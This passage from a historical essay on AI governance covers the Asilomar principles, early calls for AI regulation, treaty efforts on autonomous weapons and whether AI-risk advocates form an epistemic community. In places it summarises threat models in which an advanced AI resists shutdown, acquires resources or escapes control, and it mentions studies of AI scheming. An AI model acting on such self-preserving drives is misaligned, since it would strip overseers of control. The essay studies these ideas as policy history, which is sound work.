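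| Nobody named | Money for research on beneficial uses (2); safety throughout a system's life (6); a way to find out why an AI caused harm (7); benefits for as many people as possible (14); human choice about what to delegate to AI (16); respect for the social and civic processes that keep society healthy (17); no strong assumptions about the limits of future AI (19); planning that matches AI's importance (20); planning for catastrophic and existential risks (21); strict controls on AI that improves or copies itself (22); superintelligence only for the common good (23) |

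Some of these placements are debatable. For instance, Principles 10 and 11 do not mention developers, but they concern how people design AI systems. Under any reasonable sorting, though, most of the principles are not addressed to anyone in particular, and none is addressed to governments alone.

The omission matters most for principle 22, which reflects the old worry about a hard takeoff. It calls for "strict safety and control measures" on self-improving AI without specifying who should impose them. A company could leave the measures to its own safety team, and a legislator could cite the principle as grounds for a law.

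### What a government would have to do

Principle 3 reads: "There should be constructive and healthy exchange between AI researchers and policy-makers." A government could comply by inviting a few researchers to a hearing. If those researchers complained that officials had ignored them, the officials could reply that the exchange had been healthy. The Federal Robotics Commission that Russell and his co-authors had mentioned two years earlier would have been a much more definite request, because anyone can check whether Congress has created a commission.

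According to principle 18, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." One government might respond by giving up such weapons, another by proposing a treaty, and a third by building so many that no rival would try to catch up, then arguing that it had prevented a race. A race takes at least two countries, so no country can fully comply by itself, and each could blame the other for starting it. The principle also leaves open both questions that the 2015 document had raised about a ban: how to define the weapons and how to enforce the rule. The wording was mild even though many AI researchers had already gone further in July 2015 by signing an open letter against autonomous weapons.

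Principle 23 is closest to the concerns of AI risk advocates. It would allow people to develop superintelligence only if they followed widely held ethical ideals and worked for the good of everyone, not just one country or organisation. Bostrom had argued for much the same rule in his book. A government that took the principle seriously would have to give up any plan to use superintelligence for national advantage and stop companies on its territory from keeping the gains for themselves.

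But the principle does not settle who decides whether a project serves humanity. An American official could sincerely believe the world would be better off if the United States built superintelligence before China, and a Chinese official could believe the reverse. Both could sign the principle and keep racing. The Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* is much harder to reconcile with racing. Its signatories want development prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and strong public support for it. People could still argue about whether scientists had reached a consensus, but a government that had passed no prohibition could hardly claim to have complied.

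### California's endorsement

In April 2018 Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the California State Assembly, introduced a resolution supporting the principles. LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018) lists 52 Democrats, 20 Republicans and one independent as sponsors. The Assembly adopted the resolution in June, and the Senate adopted it on 30 August by 39 votes to none.

The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) expresses support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and related public policy. According to Capitol Weekly, a publication on the state's politics, California resolutions do not have the force of law and do not go to the governor. The resolution therefore bound no company, laboratory or state agency, and later legislators were free to ignore it. Its only requirement was that the chief clerk of the Assembly send copies to Kiley. The Future of Life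 Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) calls the vote historic but concedes that the principles do not establish enforceable policies.

In 2023 another Assembly member, Josh Hoover, proposed a nearly identical resolution. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) records that no organisation registered support or opposition. Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) shows that the Assembly approved the resolution by 74 votes to none. The resolution got no further than a Senate committee. The lack of opponents suggests that nobody expected the measure to burden them.

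A 2025 bill would stop people who develop or use AI from defending themselves in court by arguing that the AI had caused the harm autonomously. The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology industry group TechNet opposed it. *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee staff's analysis of the bill, cited the Asilomar principles and the 2018 endorsement as evidence that AI's risks were serious, while describing the principles as "aspirational rather than prescriptive". It also quoted an "admonition" about catastrophic risk that does not appear in the principles' text. The endorsement had at least given legislative staff something to cite, although the bill's supporters had many other arguments.

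In 2025, California passed SB 53, which set enforceable rules for the most advanced AI systems. These were the first such rules in the United States, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

### Objections to the wording and the drafters

Two signatories drew nearly opposite conclusions from principle 19, which warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it but disliked what he saw as a hint that superhuman AI might arrive very soon. In comments that the Future of Life Institute published with the principles, he said he worried much more about lost jobs and terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy, who had earlier proposed review boards for AI research, thought people should assume that AI would become as capable as possible and prepare for that, much as cryptographers prepare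 for the worst case. A government could therefore cite a signatory's views to justify focusing on either retraining workers or controlling superintelligence.

In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) called the two principles on transparency "much too narrow". Principle 7 applies once an AI has caused harm, and principle 8 only to courts. Hibbard expected many actions of advanced AI to be too complex and subtle for people to perceive. If so, a right to an explanation of harm is little use, because the victims may never notice the harm. He wanted transparency about what advanced systems are for and how they pursue it. This continued his 2003 argument that the main question was who would choose an AI's goals. Such transparency would also be easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a company has published a system's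 purpose but not whether the system respects "human values".

By the criteria in the 2015 research document, the principles have fairly plain weaknesses. Outsiders can verify compliance with hardly any of them, and none comes with a means of enforcement. The principles do better on two other criteria, ease of adoption and adaptability over time, but largely because they require so little. California's legislators adopted them without a single vote against, and the Assembly committee still called them relevant in 2023. By then, Hibbard's far more precise limit on computing speed was outdated.

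The choice of participants is also open to criticism. The Institute decided whom to invite, and the AI companies sent people to help write the principles that would apply to them. Two of the sponsors, Musk and Tallinn, had invested in DeepMind. Workers whose jobs AI might replace had no obvious representative. Thousands of people signed later, but they could only accept or reject a finished text. This would matter little for a private code of conduct, but it matters more once legislators endorse the text as a guide to public policy. The companies did accept principles on privacy and shared prosperity that could in theory cost them money, but no principle committed them to a definite expense.

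### The case for agreeing on general terms first

The best defence of the principles is that AI researchers could not have agreed on laws against a danger that many of them did not yet take seriously. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark recalled that in 2009 a panel of the main American association of AI researchers had reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who chaired that panel, also served on the organising committee for Asilomar, where at least 90% of the participants supported planning for existential risks and strict controls on self-improving AI. The two groups had different members, and the Institute had invited people interested in the subject, so the contrast does not show that the whole field had changed its mind. Even so, the heads of leading laboratories had now endorsed a concern that had recently been confined to a few small organisations.

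Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, treats AI researchers and campaigners as an epistemic community and, following Cross, argues that such communities are more persuasive before the terms of a debate are fixed. According to Belfield, activism in 2015 helped establish ethics, safety and benefit as the terms for discussing AI, and governments then used those terms in their national principles and strategies. Over a dozen other sets of principles followed Asilomar. The European Commission appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines, and a commissioner strongly indicated that future regulation would be based on their work.

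That sequence is suggestive, but governments had other reasons to write about AI ethics, including public anger over privacy and biased software. Belfield was also not a detached observer, because he worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose founders had taken part in both conferences.

Experts can also begin with specific measures. In 1975 geneticists met at the same conference centre to discuss experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They agreed on precautions, with stricter containment for riskier work, and decided that scientists should not yet attempt the most dangerous experiments. The following year the National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants. The nuclear arms controllers did almost the opposite of what the AI researchers did. They disagreed about full disarmament but agreed on limiting missile defence.

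The geneticists, however, knew which experiments they were about to do. In 2017 nobody knew what kind of system might become superintelligent, so it was harder to decide what a rule should cover. The defence is therefore reasonably good for the principles on superintelligence, but weak for principle 18, because researchers had already been specific about autonomous weapons.

On the five-step scale, the Asilomar document is a statement of principles. Its backers were individual signatories, it addressed a whole field or nobody in particular, and outsiders could rarely have checked whether anyone had complied. California's vote added an important supporter but made none of the requests more definite. The Future of Life Institute came slightly closer to a demand on a state when it welcomed that vote and encouraged "other governmental bodies" to support the principles too. Outsiders could have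 checked whether a parliament had endorsed them, but the Institute named no parliament and asked for nothing beyond endorsement.

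## The first demands made of states

A few people who feared advanced AI had asked governments to act before the Asilomar conference in January 2017. Eight requests made between October 2014 and February 2018 could be considered the first demand on a state. The best candidate is a March 2015 blog post by Sam Altman, then a start-up investor. This judgment uses the five-step scale's tests of who is addressed, what act is requested, whether it can be checked and what backing it has. An open letter against autonomous weapons drew far more support that July, but it named no government and was not about superintelligence.

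### Musk's remark and Altman's blog post

In answer to an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October 2014, Elon Musk, who ran SpaceX and Tesla, guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) quotes him as leaning towards "some regulatory oversight", perhaps at the national and international level. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge repeated the remarks in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, along with his comparison of building AI to summoning a demon.

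Musk did not name a government or say what the overseers should examine or forbid, so officials had no specific demand to accept or reject. A few months later he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, which it used for research grants.

Altman went much further in early March 2015, when he was president of Y Combinator, a company that funds and advises start-ups. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he wrote that "the US government, and all other governments, should regulate the development of SMI", his abbreviation for superhuman machine intelligence. He thought governments often over-regulated technology, but made an exception where human survival was at stake. He wanted the regulation to do five things.

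1. Governments would watch for groups anywhere in the world that seemed to be training such a machine or getting help from one. Companies working on it would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without revealing how.
2. Developers would take precautions once they passed a certain point. His examples were computers cut off from all networks, human approval for each round of self-improvement, and outside reviews of some of the code.
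3. The first superhuman machine would operate under three rules. It could not harm humanity, it should detect rival machines but do nothing more about them, and it should otherwise have no effect on the world.
4. Groups that complied would get plenty of research money, especially for work on safety.
5. There would be a longer-term plan for living alongside such machines, which he thought could wait.

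Anyone could have checked whether Congress had required companies to report to a regulator or funded safety research. Altman also said the job would need a new agency, because the American government had lost the technology industry's trust, and anyone could have checked whether that agency had been created. The precautions are harder to check because he never defined the point at which they would begin, whereas Hibbard's 2003 draft had at least proposed a number.

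The rules for the first machine have the weakness that Yudkowsky predicted in laws that prescribe a design. Altman admitted that nobody knew how to implement the rules. Taken literally, they would stop the machine from reporting a rival it had detected, since reporting is an action. They would also make the machine useless to whoever had paid for it.

Altman had better answers to two older objections. In 2001, Yudkowsky had worried that no ban could reach a lone hacker. Altman thought a well-funded group of very clever people was a more likely inventor, and that regulation could restrain such a group because most investors and large companies avoid breaking major laws. The enormous cost of today's leading systems supports his view. To people who feared that American rules would hand the lead to another country, he replied that "a little bit of regulation" would not cancel out American companies'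 head start. That holds only while the lead is large and the rules are light, and a threat to everyone's survival might call for heavy rules.

Altman conceded that his proposals were not nearly specific enough and said he meant to start a conversation. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, but no organisation put its name to the post. The press treated it mainly as one more warning from a famous technologist. VentureBeat's *Why Y Combinator's Sam Altman thinks AI needs regulation* linked it to recent comments by Musk and Bill Gates, and Dataconomy titled its article *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015). No new agency followed. In December 2015 Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI, and in 2023 Altman asked a Senate committee for an agency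 that would license powerful AI systems.

### The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

By then, a different group had been asking for a treaty for more than two years. Human rights and disarmament organisations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012 and launched it publicly in April 2013. Human Rights Watch coordinated it. Several of the campaign's founders had worked for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Its steering committee included the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists had once discussed missile defence.

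The Campaign wanted an international ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Its members argued that a machine should never decide to kill a person, that it could not reliably tell a civilian from a soldier, and that nobody could fairly be punished for its mistakes. All three objections could apply to a fairly crude drone, so they don't depend on superintelligence.

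Starting with a treaty was natural for these organisations, which had already helped win one and could describe the weapons they opposed. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that already restricted incendiary weapons and banned blinding lasers, offered a suitable forum. Its members held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014.

By Haas's test, the Campaign looks more like a social movement than an epistemic community. If trials showed that autonomous drones killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, that would undermine one of the Campaign's causal claims, but people who object in principle to a machine deciding to kill would have no reason to stop campaigning. AI researchers could contribute authority on what machines would soon be able to do, which the Campaign largely lacked.

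### The letter of July 2015

AI risk advocates first made demands of states in an open letter on AI weapons, announced on 28 July 2015 at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. According to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015), the letter was Stuart Russell's idea. Tegmark wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) that the Future of Life Institute had helped to organise it, and that Russell and Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, had announced it.

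The letter, published on the Future of Life Institute's website (2015), defined autonomous weapons as ones that select and engage targets without human intervention. This included a small armed helicopter that hunts for people matching a description, but not cruise missiles or drones whose human operators choose every target. The signatories thought such weapons would be feasible within years, and that if any major military power pushed ahead, an arms race was "virtually inevitable". The weapons would need no rare materials, so armies could make them cheaply, and terrorists and dictators would eventually buy them on the black market. The signatories also feared that a public backlash against AI weapons would hurt the rest of their field.

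The July 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". This was much more definite than the Asilomar principle that people should avoid an arms race. But the letter did not define "offensive" or "meaningful", so governments could still dispute whether the ban covered a gun that guards a border on its own. In January 2015 Russell had raised the problems of how to define autonomy and enforce a ban, and six months later he supported one without a full answer to either.

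The weapons' low cost makes them more dangerous, but it also makes cheating on a ban easier, because inspectors would have no uranium to count and an army could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one with new software. A defender of the letter could answer that a ban would still deter arms companies from selling such weapons openly and armies from training with them. The letter's precedents included the agreements on chemical and biological weapons, which have stigmatised those weapons and reduced their use, although some governments have cheated.

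The letter does not say who should impose the ban, but CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) calls it a letter to the United Nations. Communications of the ACM (2015), a computing magazine, in effect does the same, quoting Walsh as hoping to "help move the UN talks along". Only states can agree to a ban on weapons, and everyone involved knew about the UN talks, so the letter is very nearly a demand on an intergovernmental body.

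Its backing was far stronger than Altman's. Almost 3,000 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed, along with more than 17,000 other people. The signatories included Musk, Tegmark, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price, two of CSER's founders. Stop Killer Robots (2015), as the Campaign now calls itself, welcomed the letter as an addition to a fast-growing movement.

AI risk advocates joined a cause that others had begun and a negotiation already in progress. Their own reasons were that a race to build AI weapons could sour relations between countries that would one day have to cooperate on superintelligence, and that a treaty would give those countries some practice at cooperating.

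### Replies to the White House in 2016

In 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held workshops on AI, including one on safety and control, and in June it asked the public how to prepare for the technology. It received 161 responses, according to the White House's *Public Input and Next Steps on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

MIRI sent one of the responses to the government's questions. It began with a review of safety and control problems, and told officials that experts largely agreed AI would eventually surpass human reasoning but disagreed widely about when. This was a notable step for MIRI, which had dismissed regulation in 2001, though answering a government's questions is a much smaller commitment than campaigning for a law.

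The office published its conclusions in October. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result very promising, chiefly because the office acknowledged the debate about AI risk and recommended research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. The office also concluded that fears about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, since sensible near-term measures were much the same whether or not the fears were justified.

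Bill Hibbard was less impressed by the government's report, which had noted that many people compared the promise of AI to advances in mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) thought a better comparison was the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew this and did not want to alarm the public.

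### A report with Finnish money

The Finnish foreign ministry then paid for a report on how diplomacy could reduce existential risks. Its authors worked with the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford policy group close to the Future of Humanity Institute, and one of them was Haydn Belfield, who later wrote about activism by AI researchers. They collected more than 100 proposals at three workshops in Oxford and Helsinki, and over 50 researchers and policymakers helped them choose three. Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) recommends that the international community

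- develop rules for research on solar geoengineering, which means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space;
- plan and rehearse responses to severe pandemics caused by engineered diseases;
- build attention to, and support for, reducing existential risk in general.

None of the three is specifically about AI. Nor is any of the eight rejected ideas that the paper lists as a sample of those that reached a late stage, such as stockpiles of essential goods and a treaty on extreme climate change. The paper does list AI separately among the leading risks, and it cites a survey in which the median expert saw a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. But it says that few existing governance tools could be applied to new risks such as superintelligence, and that it is unclear what new tools should look like.

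This is good evidence of how little AI risk advocates wanted from states in early 2017, because a friendly government paid for the paper, and Muehlhauser, Tallinn, Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong were among those thanked for comments. It's weaker evidence of how worried they were, because the paper also judged proposals by how easily anyone could make progress on them. Geoengineering research had barely begun and health agencies already rehearsed for epidemics, so there was an obvious next step in both areas.

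The third recommendation came with several options, including a resolution of the UN General Assembly, a commissioner for future generations and a UN office for existential risk. The University of Oxford's announcement of the report added that specific commitments in international law would help. In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations. The report deserves little credit for that, since the UN Secretary-General's office had already considered such a commissioner in 2013.

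The Global Priorities Project hoped for wider international support, but the full report warns that efforts to raise public awareness are very hard to reverse and could alienate the technologists whose help governments would need.

### Musk and the governors

On 15 July 2017, Elon Musk told a meeting of American state governors in Rhode Island that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation. He said governments should regulate it before a disaster, rather than after one as they had with cars and aeroplanes. He suggested a regulatory agency that would learn as much as possible about AI before writing rules.

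This was far more definite than Musk's remark of 2014. He was speaking to officials with the power to act, and outsiders could have checked whether anyone had created the agency. It was less clear which government should create it, since the governors ran states and he seemed to have a national body in mind.

Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, said he was surprised that Musk wanted regulation before anyone knew what they were dealing with. Musk answered that the agency's first job would be to find out. His answer is also a fair reply to Yudkowsky's old complaint that legislators would write rules about something they did not understand, but it assumes that an agency could learn fast enough and that companies would show it what they were doing.

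No national regulator followed. Congress created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018, but instructed it to consider how the United States could advance AI for defence. An official who took seriously Musk's warnings about AI's power, but not those about its danger, might well have supported such a commission.

### The letter to the UN weapons convention

In August 2017, a month after Musk spoke to the governors, Walsh released a second letter on autonomous weapons at an AI conference in Melbourne. Its 116 signatories had founded robotics and AI companies in 26 countries, and included Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. They addressed the letter to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's members had agreed in December 2016 to set up a formal group of government experts, but cancelled the group's first meeting because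 some countries had not paid their dues.

The founders were clearer than the signatories of 2015 about whom they were asking, but vaguer about what they wanted. They urged the member states to double their efforts at the next meeting and to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". Newspapers widely reported this as a call for a ban, but the text did not ask for one, and a government could have met the request by putting more effort into the talks.

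When the group of experts met that November, the Campaign showed *Slaughterbots*, a short film by Russell and the Future of Life Institute in which swarms of tiny drones kill students and politicians. Two years later the convention's members endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles, including one that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

### *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*

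In February 2018, 26 researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They came from the Future of Humanity Institute, CSER, OpenAI and several other organisations, some of which had no special interest in superintelligence. They considered how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI that already existed or was plausible within five years. For instance, a fraudster might automate emails tailored to each victim, or a propagandist might fake a video of a politician. The researchers left out the danger of an AI escaping its makers' control.

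*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) made four main recommendations, only the first directed mainly at governments. It was that policymakers should collaborate closely with technical researchers to investigate, prevent and reduce malicious uses of AI. This resembles the Asilomar principle of healthy exchange between the two groups, and it is almost as hard to check whether policymakers have followed it. The other three were that researchers should consider how others might misuse their work, borrow good practices from fields such as computer security, and bring more kinds of people into the discussion.

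The clearest follow-up to the report came from OpenAI, a company where some of its authors worked. In February 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. The report had suggested that researchers experiment with this kind of restraint.

### Which request has the best claim

| Request | Addressee | Act requested | Can outsiders check? | Backers | Subject |
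|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, October 2014 | Nobody named | Perhaps some oversight | No | Himself | AI as a threat to humanity |
| Altman, March 2015 | The US and all other governments | Regulation with five parts, run by a new agency | Partly | Himself | Superhuman AI |
| Weapons letter, July 2015 | Nobody named, but meant for the UN | A ban | Mostly | About 20,000 people and the Future of Life Institute | Weapons |
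| MIRI's submission, 2016 | A White House office | Attention to safety problems | Hardly | MIRI | Advanced AI |
| Finnish-funded report, early 2017 | The international community | Geoengineering rules, pandemic exercises, general attention to existential risk | Partly | Its authors | Existential risks, with no separate request on AI |
| Musk, July 2017 | US governors | An agency that studies AI, then regulates it | Mostly | Himself | AI as a threat to civilisation |
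| Founders' letter, August 2017 | Members of the UN weapons convention | Greater efforts to prevent an arms race | Hardly | 116 company founders | Weapons |
| *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, February 2018 | Policymakers in general | Collaboration with researchers | Hardly | 26 authors | Present and near-term misuse |

Altman's post is the earliest entry that names a government and specifies what it should do. He published it on a personal blog and spoke only for himself, but he addressed governments directly, and the five-step scale does not require a demand to have many backers. Hibbard's 2003 draft was more detailed, but he addressed it to a mailing list rather than to a government.

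The July 2015 letter on autonomous weapons was the first demand, if a demand must have an organisation or a large part of a field behind it. The letter named no addressee, but this matters little because the organisers made their target plain. Its subject is a more important limitation, since a government could have banned autonomous weapons completely and left every company free to build superintelligence.

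The calls for rules on superhuman AI came from two entrepreneurs speaking for themselves. The requests with many signatures concerned weapons, and the large 2018 report concerned misuse. It was easier to gather support on weapons and fraud, because researchers could sign without believing that machines would ever surpass humans.

### The weapons talks in late 2026

The treaty the Campaign has sought since 2012 still does not exist. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for a binding agreement, and the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a review conference in Geneva that November. A few days earlier, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that civilians would be dangerously exposed if states did not act decisively.

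Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, according to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Russia's objections over procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and diplomats spent hours of the last night arguing over a few words.

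The conference ended in a compromise after four in the morning on 21 November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that members will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but have not committed to making it binding. The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, described this as an agreement to start drafting an international instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Tegmark, still speaking for the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had settled for a fourteenth year of talking about the problem.

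Both descriptions are defensible. The members agreed to keep working towards an instrument, but they had already told their expert group in 2023 to formulate elements of one, and the countries that opposed binding rules can still veto them in 2028. The signatories of 2015 were roughly right about the technology. Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike targets on their own have already been used in war, though not yet widely. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Brazil's ambassador. Goertzel and Pitt had predicted the same in 2012 about attempts to restrain AGI.

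The precedents the signatories chose suggest that slow progress alone doesn't mean failure. The ban on blinding lasers came into force twelve years after a government first raised it, and expert talks on autonomous weapons have now lasted about as long. But blinding lasers mattered little to the great powers, while AI weapons may be central to their plans.

Some observers want willing countries to negotiate outside the convention, where no country would have a veto. Opponents of landmines did this in the 1990s after talks under the same convention had produced only weak limits, and they won a treaty banning the weapons within about a year and a half. More than 160 countries have joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China have not.

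## Whether policy was the last of the four conditions to be met

By early 2018 a few AI risk advocates had asked governments to act. If policy was the last of Haas's four conditions to be met, the advocates must already have shared values, causal beliefs and standards of evidence. Haas does not say how much agreement is enough. Cross cites a complaint from another political scientist, Claire Dunlop, that Haas never makes clear which condition matters most. Cross also thinks communities can be strong or weak, so asking only whether one exists is too crude. Any date for when a condition was met is therefore approximate.

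It is also hard to decide whose agreement counts. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) compares belonging to the AI safety community with being a progressive or a conservative. People belong because they share its concerns, and there is no formal membership. Frazier concludes that the community cannot be precisely defined.

### Values

AI risk advocates probably met the condition on values first. Bostrom set out those values in two early articles. In 2002 he defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He suggested that people who care about humanity as a whole should try above all to maximise the chance of an acceptable outcome. In 2003 he argued that a utilitarian who counts all future lives should accept a delay of more than ten million years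 in space colonisation if the delay lowered existential risk by one percentage point.

These values did not determine people's views on policy. Someone who would wait ten million years for a little more safety ought to welcome a moratorium that worked, but Yudkowsky rejected a moratorium in 2001 because he thought it would fail. Joy and Hibbard also feared for human survival, and they came to different conclusions about what governments should do.

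Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement and now criticises it, objects to the values themselves. In Hendrix's podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Torres argues that people who talk of existential risk would count it as a catastrophe if humanity stayed as it is and never became "posthuman". Bostrom's definition leaves room for this, since it covers lost potential as well as extinction. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critique of how AI safety research treats anti-Black racism, draws on work by Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru that traces the movement's ideas to eugenics. These criticisms may be reasons to reject the values, but they aren't evidence that members failed to share them, and if anything the critics describe a more unified movement than its members would.

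Agreement may have weakened as the movement grew. Shazeda Ahmed, who has researched the field, told Hendrix about people who wore effective altruist merchandise but said they liked the community more than some of its ideas. Still, someone can want to prevent human extinction without caring about space colonisation, and Haas requires only values that give members a reason to act together.

### Causal beliefs

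SIAI had a causal theory by 2001. An AI with badly designed goals might improve itself until nobody could correct it, and would then pursue those goals at humanity's expense. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a more general argument. A machine built to play chess cannot win if someone switches it off, and it can usually play better with more computing power, so it has reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. The same applies to nearly any other goal. Bostrom later called this tendency "instrumental convergence".

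The best recent evidence on who believes this is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10% responded. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For five of these statements, the table gives the share of all respondents who agreed and then each group's average rating.

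| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives to preserve themselves | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
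| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found two clusters of belief. Respondents who expected AIs to be mere tools also tended to think that people could switch them off and that the risks were overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control and tended to want more caution.

The 77% in the last row shows less agreement than it seems to. It and the 43% in the first row add up to 120%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of respondents thought both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated.

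The safety researchers matter most for Haas's condition, but they made up only about 9% of the sample, or roughly ten people. Their averages probably come from only seven, since every one is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7 and 4.71 is 33/7). Most had been fellows of a single Cambridge programme, which also paid for the survey. They firmly rejected the idea that people can always turn off a dangerous AI. But on self-preservation, the central step in Omohundro's argument, their average was only 0.36 above the academics' and still short of "agree". They differed from their colleagues more over how serious the danger is than over this part of the explanation for it.

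Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term. Those who knew more about it were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suspects that some scepticism comes from not having read the research. The link could also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field had respondents read either a short passage by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news article on AI. None of these texts changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. Reading a few paragraphs is a weak test of how reading the wider research might affect people, but the result gives little support to the idea that sceptics only need more information.

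A divided profession can still contain an epistemic community, as with the Keynesians in economics. More seriously, Fisher and Severini (2025) question in *Making AI Inevitable* whether technical expertise is what divides the two sides. They argue that disagreements about the future of AI depend largely on assumptions about history and how technologies develop. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament and his own fears to being "mildly depressed". If he is right, the people who know most about neural networks have no special authority on this question.

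Haas also required shared causal beliefs about how possible policies would lead to outcomes, and AI risk advocates took much longer to agree on these. In 2020 Luke Muehlhauser, who funded much of the research, still did not know whether stricter regulation would make a catastrophe more or less likely. Doctors had faced a similar problem with cholera. They had known for decades that it killed people, but they needed to know how it spread before they could recommend the right measures. According to Cross, scientists disagreed until the late 1890s about whether a microbe or foul vapours caused the disease, and their eventual consensus made the first international sanitary rules possible.

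If sharing an explanation of the danger is enough, SIAI's small circle met the second condition in the early 2000s. If members must also agree on which policies would reduce the danger, hardly anyone could claim to have met the condition before about 2020. Even then, *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a project published by the research organisation FAR.AI, interviewed AI safety experts about what would help. It aimed partly to capture ideas too ill-defined or intuitive for earlier surveys, which does not suggest a settled theory.

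### Standards of evidence

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that the people worried about advanced AI already formed an epistemic community. It examines how they produce and spread knowledge through web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. An announcement of a talk by Ahmed at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, describes a culture that combines moral convictions with claims to knowledge. The paper defines an epistemic community by its shared values and methods of producing knowledge. This definition omits two of Haas's conditions, including a policy enterprise, so the paper's conclusion does not show that the field had one.

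*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, supports the idea that members of the field share ways of deciding what to believe. Many researchers publish first on the forum LessWrong or on the more selective Alignment Forum, which admits people once existing members trust their work. They consider academic journals too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is like three years at the frontier of AI. Researchers often know one another socially and get their money from the same few donors. Transformer gets most of its own funding from one of these donors, Coefficient Giving, so it had no obvious interest in exaggerating the problem.

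A close circle of researchers can still disagree about evidence. Transformer quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, as calling the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided". Researchers in that area study how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Others have compared studies of "scheming" by AI systems to research on ape language 50 years ago, when scientists who wanted to find language in apes read too much into what they saw. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), one expert says the field does not yet accept studies of people as a necessary part of evaluating AI.

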